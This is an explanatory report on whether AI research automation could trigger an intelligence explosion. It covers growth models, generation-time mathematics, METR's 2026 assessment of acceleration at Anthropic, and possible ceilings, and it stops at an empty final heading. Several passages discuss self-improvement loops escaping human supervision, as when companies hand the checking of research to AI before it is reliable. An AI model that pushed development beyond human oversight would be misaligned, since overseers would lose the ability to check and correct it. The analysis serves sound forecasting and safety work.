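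Software could still improve greatly within a year if the ratio is below 1. At 0.7, each doubling of efficiency takes 35% longer than the last, so if the first takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Eth and Davidson call this a fizzle, but the five doublings would fit within a year and make the software about thirty times as efficient.

They estimate that the efficiency of language-model software now doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between training efficiency, which doubles about every eight months, and the cost of running a model, which halves in under four months but partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They guess that full automation would cut the doubling time to a month or two, and their scenarios start from that pace before any further acceleration.

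The reason to expect this jump is that the chips used to train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years probably millions. But the first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of a human expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Duplicated effort also limits the gain. A thousand times as much labour speeds research up a thousandfold if λ is 1, but only about 32 times if it is 0.5 and 8 times if it is 0.3.

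### What the history of research suggests

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, so researchers usually infer λ/β from past growth. If software has improved at a steady rate, growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional reasoning that if algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown, the loop should explode once AI does the research.

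Eth and Davidson give a rough example using algorithms of all kinds. The typical class of algorithm has become about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees have grown by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a ratio of 4, though Eth and Davidson warn against putting much weight on it. They also report more careful estimates for several fields from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. The last column below assumes that λ is 1.

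| Field | Central estimate of λ/β | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Solving logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 0.61 |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these to modern AI, but its estimate is uncertain. The 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with both a fizzle and an explosion. Epoch AI's preliminary internal work suggested that the ratio for language models is at least as high.

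The best-known evidence on the other side is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. Davidson and colleagues take a β of 3.1 for the whole American economy from it (3.4 in one passage). If λ is 1, the number of researchers has to rise more than eightfold each time productivity doubles to keep progress steady. An AI research loop with those returns would stall almost at once, because each doubling would take over four times as long as the last.

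But the same kind of evidence gives very different results for different technologies. For computer chips, Davidson and colleagues use a β of only 0.2, the lowest of any sector studied. Thorstad used chips to show how much harder research becomes, and his figures give a similar value. Research productivity fell eighteenfold, so research effort had to double a little over four times to keep up the pace. Over a similar period, transistor numbers rose 33-million-fold, or 25 doublings. Four divided by 25 is 0.16, close to the published estimate. The research got much harder, but the chips improved by so much more that a self-sustaining loop with those returns would have accelerated.

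For software, Davidson and colleagues put β at about 1, but say it has proved hard to estimate. If λ is also 1, software research by AI is exactly on the threshold. Eth and Davidson's best guess for the ratio is 1 to 4, partly because they adjusted the estimates upwards. They allowed up to a doubling for techniques that add to the gains from better training, such as fine-tuning and faster ways of running a model, and perhaps another doubling for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. Both adjustments are reasonable in direction, but their sizes are guesses, and the evidence for an explosion is much weaker without them.

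The estimates have other weaknesses. Counting researchers ignores changes in how good they are. Most of the data concern the computing power needed to train a system, but the loop in the model depends on the power needed to run one, which determines how many AI researchers the available chips can support. The method also assumes steady growth, and growth in an explosion would not be steady. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns to research away from steady growth as work still to be done. Evidence that AI is already speeding up work at AI companies doesn't show that these returns are above the threshold, because research can get faster even when they aren't.

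The model also treats researchers as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This is a good objection to counting weak AI systems as fractions of a researcher, but it has less force once an AI can match the best human researchers, because every copy would then be as good as they are. Ord, by contrast, regards the model as something like a lower bound on what might happen. When A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion of labour, in which the number of researchers grows but their intelligence does not, whereas AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

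### Letting the chips improve too

The stock of chips wouldn't really stay fixed, because AI could also help to design chips and to pay for more of them. Davidson and colleagues combine these loops in a single condition for explosive growth. With duplication left out, it is

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_G/(α × β_G) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks AI performs in goods production (Y), software research (S), chip research (H) or all other research (G). Labour's share of production, α, is about 0.6.

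Suppose AI does all the software research and 5% of everything else. Software contributes 1 to the total, chip research 0.25, goods 0.05 and other research about 0.03. The sum is about 1.33, so growth is explosive. With these figures, automating a little over 13% of the tasks in every sector would also make growth explosive. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a later version of the paper, simulates full automation in software and 5% elsewhere, and reaches a singularity within six years.

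The 13% threshold is surprisingly low because the January version assumes that more work on one task can always make up for less work on another, so enormous progress on the automated tasks drives growth in the rest of the economy. Bottlenecks could break this assumption. Davidson and colleagues give the example of shoes, where an unlimited supply of left ones doesn't help anyone who is short of right ones. They accept that the ease of substituting between tasks is one of the most important things to find out. According to the later version, the result survives bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough, but this second condition makes the formula less simple, and simplicity was its appeal.

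### Would experiments run short of chips?

The most serious bottleneck for AI research is computing power. Researchers test new algorithms by training models with them, and extra researchers can't do this if the chips are busy. The historical estimates all come from periods when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on the additional chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also gives limits on computing power and data as a reason software progress might slow.

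It is easier to see what the two sides disagree about if the equation has a separate term for experiments:

growth rate of A = δ × L^a × E^b ÷ A^β

Here E is the number of useful experiments the chips can run. The same returns can produce an explosion or a slowdown, depending on whether useful experiments come to need less computing power. As an illustration, let a and b both be 0.5 and β be 0.7. If better algorithms proportionally reduce the computing power each experiment needs, E doubles whenever A does. Labour and experiments together then contribute an exponent of 1, which is 0.3 more than β, and the model behaves like the bottom row of the first table. But if a useful experiment always takes as much computing power as before, E stays fixed. Labour then contributes only 0.5, the difference is −0.2, and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

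Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think they would. If a better algorithm let people train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Researchers can also learn a good deal about large models from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Huge numbers of AI researchers could check each experiment for mistakes before it runs, stop it as soon as the result is clear and spend far longer analysing it. They could also turn to work that needs few chips, such as improving a model's instructions or its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks.

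These arguments don't settle the matter. A laptop can run older experiments, but useful ones may always require models about as large as the biggest anyone can train. It is also easier to predict how a familiar method will scale than to tell whether a new method that works in small models will work in big ones. Choosing and checking experiments more carefully would help, but only up to a point if the number of experiments stays the same.

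Eth and Davidson also raise a problem for their own view. In the past, each increase in computing power let researchers try ideas that were useless at smaller scales, and they may have been making the easiest discoveries at each new scale. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would reach no new scales, and the remaining discoveries might get harder much faster than in the historical data.

They respond by cutting their best guess for the ratio λ/β from 1–4 to about 0.5–2. The middle of the new range on a logarithmic scale is exactly 1, which puts a software intelligence explosion right on the borderline. Anyone who thinks the bottleneck is a bit worse than they do should expect progress to fizzle out. They suggest checking whether past advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, depended on the growth in computing power, which would provide better evidence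 than either side has now.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50%, compared with about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, but their order makes sense because building more chips would relieve a shortage of them. However, chip production is also the slowest of the three loops.

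### Why infinity needs shorter and shorter generations

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, with each discovery immediately making every AI researcher more productive. In practice, many discoveries help only when they go into a new model, and training a leading model can take months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord works out how this delay changes the mathematics and concludes that growth to infinity is much harder to get than the continuous models suggest.

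If every generation takes the same time, only a finite number fit into any period, and each adds a finite improvement. The total therefore can't become infinite by any particular date, though it can become enormous. Suppose λ − β is 0.3 and software efficiency doubles in the first six months. The continuous model reaches infinity after 32 months. If improvements arrive only at the end of each six-month generation, then after 30 months the software is about 138 times as efficient as at the start, and after 36 months it is about 742 times as efficient.

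For a quantity to reach infinity in finite time, the generations have to get shorter. Ord proves that it happens if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many generations.
2. The gains add up to infinity.

If both conditions hold, infinitely many generations fit into a finite time and the quantity grows past every limit. Both are necessary. If only finitely many generations can happen before any given date, the total gain by that date is finite, and even the gains from infinitely many generations can add up to a finite amount.

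Infinitely many generations fit into a finite time only if their lengths shrink fast enough. If the first takes a year and each one after it takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit, though very slowly. A thousand of them take about seven and a half years, and a million take a little over fourteen. The size of the gains hardly matters, since even a fixed gain per generation, or one that shrinks slowly enough, adds up to infinity.

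A process can reach infinity and still be slow, as one of Ord's comparisons shows if the first generation takes a year. In one process, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A is still finite at any given date, but if it starts at 1, it passes 2,000 before the end of the second year, and the next generation takes it to a number with 620 digits. In the other process, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, which reaches infinity after about a century. People living through the first process would have far more reason to worry. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that generation time controls whether an explosion can keep accelerating, and that large gains can't make up for a loop that stops getting shorter.

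### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, described the simplest explosion of this kind in 1985. Suppose that AI takes over the research behind Moore's law, and that it runs on the computers it is improving. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total is

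2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

and the model reaches infinite speed at the end of the fourth year.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time even if speed doesn't double with each one. It is enough for the nth generation to be n² times as fast as the first. If it is only n times as fast, the generation times shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, and their total grows without limit.

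Suppose that no generation can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers still have to make the chips and install them. The series becomes 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and so on. At the end of year four, when speed becomes infinite in Solomonoff's model, the computers have doubled in speed five times and are 32 times as fast as at the start. After that they double four times a year, which makes them 16 times faster each year. With a minimum of one month, they are 64 times as fast at the end of year four and then improve by a factor of about 4,000 a year. A minimum generation time therefore turns the explosion into ordinary exponential growth, but that growth can still be far faster than any industry has achieved.

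Ord's examples of generation times range from decades for replacing the most advanced method of printing chips, to months for improving the main training run, to seconds for redesigning scaffolding. The very short loops change only a small part of the system. Redesigning the scaffolding, for example, leaves the model itself unchanged. These loops therefore probably run out of improvements quickly unless something else also gets better.

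Eth and Davidson are more hopeful about shortening the training run. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, developers could use a threefold gain to finish sooner and the other tenfold gain to train a larger model. They argue that if each run is shorter than the last, training times could eventually approach zero. But runs of 2 months, then 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 can keep getting shorter without falling below one month. Even runs that do approach zero may shrink so slowly that their total length grows without limit, as in the series 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their argument about incentives is stronger. Companies choose how long to train by weighing an earlier finish against the cost of chips, and during an explosion they would have a strong reason to finish early, because a model that took months to train would be out of date before it was ready.

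*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a conclusion about delays similar to Ord's. Once enough research is under way, the length of the development cycle limits how fast improvements can build on one another. In the same model, companies that share their improvements can form a self-amplifying loop even if none of them would form one alone, so someone measuring only one company could miss it.

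Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times. The more familiar doubling time is a poor substitute because it combines the length of a generation with the size of the gain. If a company's gains kept growing while every generation took six months, its doubling time would fall towards zero even though its loop was not getting shorter. Rising growth rates also don't show that growth is approaching infinity. If a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would outgrow any exponential without ever becoming infinite.

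The loop could be too fast for people to manage even without accelerating. Ord points out that if automation made research ten times as fast and then stopped speeding it up, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. A safety test or new law that takes a year to prepare would then be ten years of progress out of date when it arrived.

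## How much is AI already speeding up its own development?

It is hard to measure the returns that decide whether an improvement loop would accelerate, but easier to measure how fast AI companies are improving their models now. Measurements of that speed bear on three claims: that AI is speeding up AI research, that the speed-up is growing, and that the loop can run without people. By November 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up research at one leading company, and weaker evidence that the speed-up was still growing. Neither that company nor its outside reviewers claimed that the loop could yet run without people.

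### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. According to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews. They also studied internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of this data, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, the computing power used for training, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents.

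METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before.

The ranges quoted for this estimate don't all describe the same thing. For example, thezvi presents 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval, but METR gave those numbers only as values that wouldn't surprise it.

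| What METR estimated | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times | – |
| Anthropic's overall pace on well-specified tasks, relative to March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

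The two middle rows come from Bot Mutiny's summary. They matter because the confidence interval covers only the statistical noise in one method of analysis. With other methods, the estimate falls as low as 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration.

Much of the evidence comes from models the public has never used. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR saw data on three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Including the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

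METR mentions two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic may have understated the abilities of its earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case its own scores could be the better guide. Anthropic may also have sped up more than its competitors, but METR assessed only Anthropic, so its assessment can't show what competitors' unreleased models would add.

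The index also has the same problem of scale as chess ratings. METR compares the points gained per year in two periods, so it doesn't matter where the zero is, but the comparison does assume that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. If points near the top are easier to gain, steady progress will look like acceleration. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes this problem worse. The best models already get most of the questions right, so fewer questions separate a good model from a better one.

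METR also limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, explain that a program or a language model can grade these tasks, while "messy" tasks have goals that are harder to define. A self-improving loop needs automatic checks more than anything else, so it isn't surprising that progress is fastest on tasks that have them. AI could double the pace of work on gradable tasks while bringing a much smaller improvement in other work, such as choosing which research project to pursue.

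### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without that AI, so AI is multiplying its pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). If Anthropic were instead moving at 1.4 times its old pace, AI's multiplier would be about 1.3, and at 3 times its old pace, about 2.1. Engineers already had some help from AI in the period used for comparison, so AI's full effect is probably somewhat larger.

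METR is confident that the computing power Anthropic uses to train its models doesn't explain the acceleration, because that computing power is still growing but its growth hasn't sped up. METR is less sure about other causes, though it thinks some of them played a large part in late 2025.

AI progress has accelerated sharply before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. That was roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and put more effort into reinforcement learning. AI could do far less of the research then, so a change in training methods can nearly double the pace by itself. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures but no sign of one on a fourth, an index built from unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML. METR's earlier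 period begins in March 2024, so the doubling it reports came on top of this acceleration.

In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model said that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff had reported about half that gain with a model called Claude Mythos 5.

A company whose staff were 12 times as productive might still make progress only twice as fast. In the growth model from the last section, the exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.3, 12 times as much research labour speeds up progress by a factor of 12^0.3, or about 2.1. Researchers may also be waiting for experiments to finish, in which case faster coding helps them little.

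The simpler explanation is that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR said the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

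Experiments would be better evidence than surveys, but they have become difficult to run. Using data from February to June 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. It started a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the results. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and their absence probably made the measured benefit too small. Lower pay may also have changed who signed up. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably measure how long each task took.

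So the 20% slowdown is weak evidence about AI tools in late 2026, and no newer experiment has replaced the one that found it. The case that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic depends on the benchmark trend, on METR having ruled out computing power as the explanation, and on interviews and data available to METR but not to the public.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

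According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need this information, among other things, to check whether improvement is becoming harder or easier. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even someone who saw all of it might still be unsure.

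Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster" and so increase the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument for withholding a training method, but it is harder to apply to a summary figure, such as how much of the progress came from better algorithms, though even that might help a competitor decide where to look. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

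METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR says its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

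### Had Anthropic crossed its own warning threshold?

Anthropic has committed to watching for a dramatic acceleration of its research, so it matters whether AI is making that research 1.5 times or twice as fast. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

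The private version was less definite. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private figures, and thought it more informative to call this about two than below two.

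In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her reading of the November assessment and Anthropic's policy that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed.

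These disagreements are about small differences in an uncertain number. With a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, nobody can say in which month the pace doubled, or even be sure that it has. A company that waits for proof that it has crossed such a threshold will therefore respond late. Anthropic had an interest in looking fast because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, but its public statement in August was more modest than its private one.

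### What the companies count

AI companies publish other figures about how much of their work AI does, but few of these figures measure speed. In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude, its family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code that passed review and was merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure is a share of lines of code, so it counts a line of routine code the same as a line that implements an important idea.

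Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Writing code is only part of the job, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. But using standard economic assumptions, METR researcher Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers.

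In a simple model, coding contributes one third of the value of research, other work contributes the rest, and researchers divide their time as before. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by 8^(1/3), or 2. If coding contributes half, the multiplier is about 2.8. Both results assume that a line of code is as valuable as before. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in coding is fourfold, and with a one-third share, research output is multiplied by only about 1.6. Kwa acknowledges that he assumes equal quality and that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

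In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that comes closer to measuring automation. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude takes charge of the work while people supervise. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error in how Claude judges its own role would affect the index.

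Claude's share of the work is also different from the speed-up it produces. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the pace, Claude would also need to help substantially with the other 74%. That fits what Anthropic staff told METR, that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance.

OpenAI instead reported a milestone in *Research Acceleration* (2026), saying that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. The definition allows for human intervention, and over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still needed it. OpenAI and Anthropic are measuring different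 things, so their figures can't show which company has automated more of its research.

### Is the speed-up growing?

If the pace of progress doubles once and then holds steady, that is a speedup but not an intelligence explosion. METR's figure of 1.9 compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate afterwards, so a single lasting increase could produce the same figure as a pace that rose every month.

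Other figures do suggest growth. Claude's share of leading work rose steeply between February and August, and the productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff have doubled in a few months. METR thinks AI's contribution to the acceleration has increased. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how AI could accelerate AI research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In September, Anthropic's technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 times or more.

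It is less clear whether the rise in the benchmark estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 is meaningful. The interval around 1.9 includes 1.7, and the difference came from adding models to the data.

Extrapolating the automation index is riskier still. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasts whom thezvi quotes, extended Anthropic's data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of the year. But the result depends on which curve you choose. A straight line through only the February and August figures reaches 100% in early 2028, while an exponential reaches it before the end of 2026.

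Revenue is a poor measure of how much AI is speeding up its own development, even though it has been growing faster. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of eight times a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's, which can happen even if neither company speeds up.

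However, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'Intelligence Explosion'?* (2026) that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. If better models keep making research faster, they should eventually do better on these tasks, so flat results count against a growing speed-up at OpenAI. One company's set of tasks is a narrow basis for a conclusion about the whole field.

Even if the pace is still rising, it might not keep rising by itself. AI can speed up research by taking over tasks that people used to do, but that acceleration ends when no such tasks are left. After that, progress keeps accelerating only if better software adds research labour faster than ideas get harder to find. For example, if the exponents λ and β are such that λ − β = −0.1, automation could double the pace over a year or two, after which each further doubling of efficiency would take about 7%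 longer than the last. During the automation phase, the data might look much like the start of an explosion.

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham's note for METR lists evidence on the returns to research when growth isn't steady as still missing. Anthropic's own records might now contain that evidence, because the company's pace has changed while the growth of its training compute hasn't sped up. But Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress.

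METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, data, or computing power for training or experiments would become significant bottlenecks to the acceleration over the next 12 months. This is some evidence against the argument that AI researchers would run short of chips for their experiments, since Anthropic already has more research labour than before. But METR says that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it isn't confident in its current view. The finding also covers only one year, and it doesn't show what would happen if the stock of chips were fixed, because Anthropic keeps buying more.

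### Could the loop run without people?

Anthropic counts AI development as recursive self-improvement only if it is fully autonomous, which it was not in October 2026. METR reports that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. However, researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested to them that such contributions might come soon.

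In a small study a few months earlier, *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. The researchers repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

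Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and researchers who have already answered a question themselves may judge another answer harshly. The models were also older than the ones METR studied. Even so, the result is consistent with METR's finding. The agents could do work that a computer can check, such as making a program run, but fell short where somebody had to judge whether the research was good. AI development without people would require AI to make that judgement too, including about its own successor.

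People can remain important even if they do very little of the work. If researchers spend an hour checking each result and AI produces ten times as many results, the researchers will need to check faster, check less or become the slowest step. A company under competitive pressure may then hand the checking to AI before AI is good at it, which could leave AI development without human supervision it still needs.

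Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Seventeen of them expected a gradual progression towards more autonomous AI, which Field and colleagues divide into three stages: AI speeds up human researchers, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles alone. One professor said that at the last stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try by all means to remove the humans.

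The interviews took place in August and September 2025, just before the acceleration that METR dates from October. In four of them, researchers described systems that could manage software tasks of one or two hours, and expected future systems to handle research projects of 40 hours or more. A year later, OpenAI described its research intern as able to do work fairly close to that length, but with people directing it. Measured against these stages, the leading companies had reached collaboration but not the full loop.

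Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They aren't a representative sample of the profession. Field and colleagues found many of the 182 people they invited through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and asked participants to recommend others, so people who take the subject seriously were more likely to be included. The disagreements between participants are more informative. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers see newer models and better data, but they also work with colleagues who expect rapid progress and for employers that depend on it.

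The interviews don't show which group is right, and the gap in information between them may widen. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release such models to the public. The most common reason for keeping them internal was that a release would help competitors. Another was limited computing power, since chips that serve customers can't also be used for research. Anthropic's unreleased models already partly fit the description of capable research models kept for internal use. If a company did fully automate AI development, it would probably do so with a model that outsiders had never tested, and they would have to learn about it from the company or from reviewers it had given access.

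## Where would an explosion stop, and could another follow?

Even an improvement loop that ran without people would stop somewhere. Kurzweil himself, quoted by Ord, found it hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world". But an explosion may stop well below the highest level any machine can reach, so once the first superintelligence stopped improving, another machine could still outperform it.

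A superintelligence could lose its lead to its own successor if the loop that produced it is still running, or to a rival if another company or country runs a separate explosion that gets further. If the technical approach behind it has stalled, it could also be overtaken by a system built on a new approach with more room for improvement.

Another explosion could come from a successor to the stalled superintelligence, a rival, or a new approach. A successor needs room for improvement within the current approach. A rival needs chips, energy and time, and a leader that doesn't suppress it. A new approach helps only if the limits of the old approach, not the laws of physics, stopped the first explosion. These cases can overlap, since the superintelligence might discover the new approach and use it to build its own successor.

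### What could stop the loop

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling. The table orders them roughly from most local to most fundamental, and the last column lists what might get a machine past each one.

| Ceiling | Why progress would stop there | What might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The starting AI | Its own weaknesses stall the process early | A different starting point |
| Training data | The data leave out many skills, especially ones people can't put into words | Experiments and practice in the real world |
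| Algorithms | Even the best possible neural network may make poor use of its chips | A different kind of algorithm |
| Hardware | Even the best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits | A different kind of computer |
| Resources | The solar system has one star, out of about 200 billion in the galaxy | Expansion to other stars, which would be very slow |
| Intelligence itself | A perfect reasoner would still need experiments and couldn't predict chaotic systems | Nothing |

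Only the last ceiling applies to every possible machine. Ord warns that people sometimes assume an explosion would continue until it reached that ceiling, and then describe the resulting machine as all-knowing or perfectly rational. A machine that stalled for lack of data might be brilliant at mathematics but mediocre at nursing. Even a perfect reasoner could lose an unfair game. For example, a flawless chess player who starts without a queen should expect to lose to a grandmaster.

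A system could also stall because it has become too large or complicated to improve further. It would then stop without being close to perfect in any respect.

Ord thinks an explosion might go through four phases:

1. Human researchers do the work, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the generation time falls, so the growth rate itself rises.
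3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

This sequence assumes that each generation improves on the last by a fixed percentage. If each generation added only a fixed amount, growth at machine speed would be linear. Ord finds the percentage assumption quite plausible but doesn't claim to have shown that it's right.

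The last two phases together form an S-curve, and the simplest equation for one is

dA/dt = kA × (1 − A/K)

where A is capability, K is the ceiling and k is the early growth rate. When A is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. At a tenth of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate is still 90% of what it was at the start. At half the ceiling it is 50%, and at nine tenths it is 10%. So there is little warning. If capability doubles every three months early on, it goes from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it in under ten months, and anyone with noisy measurements could easily miss the first signs of a slowdown.

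### A plateau and a second climb

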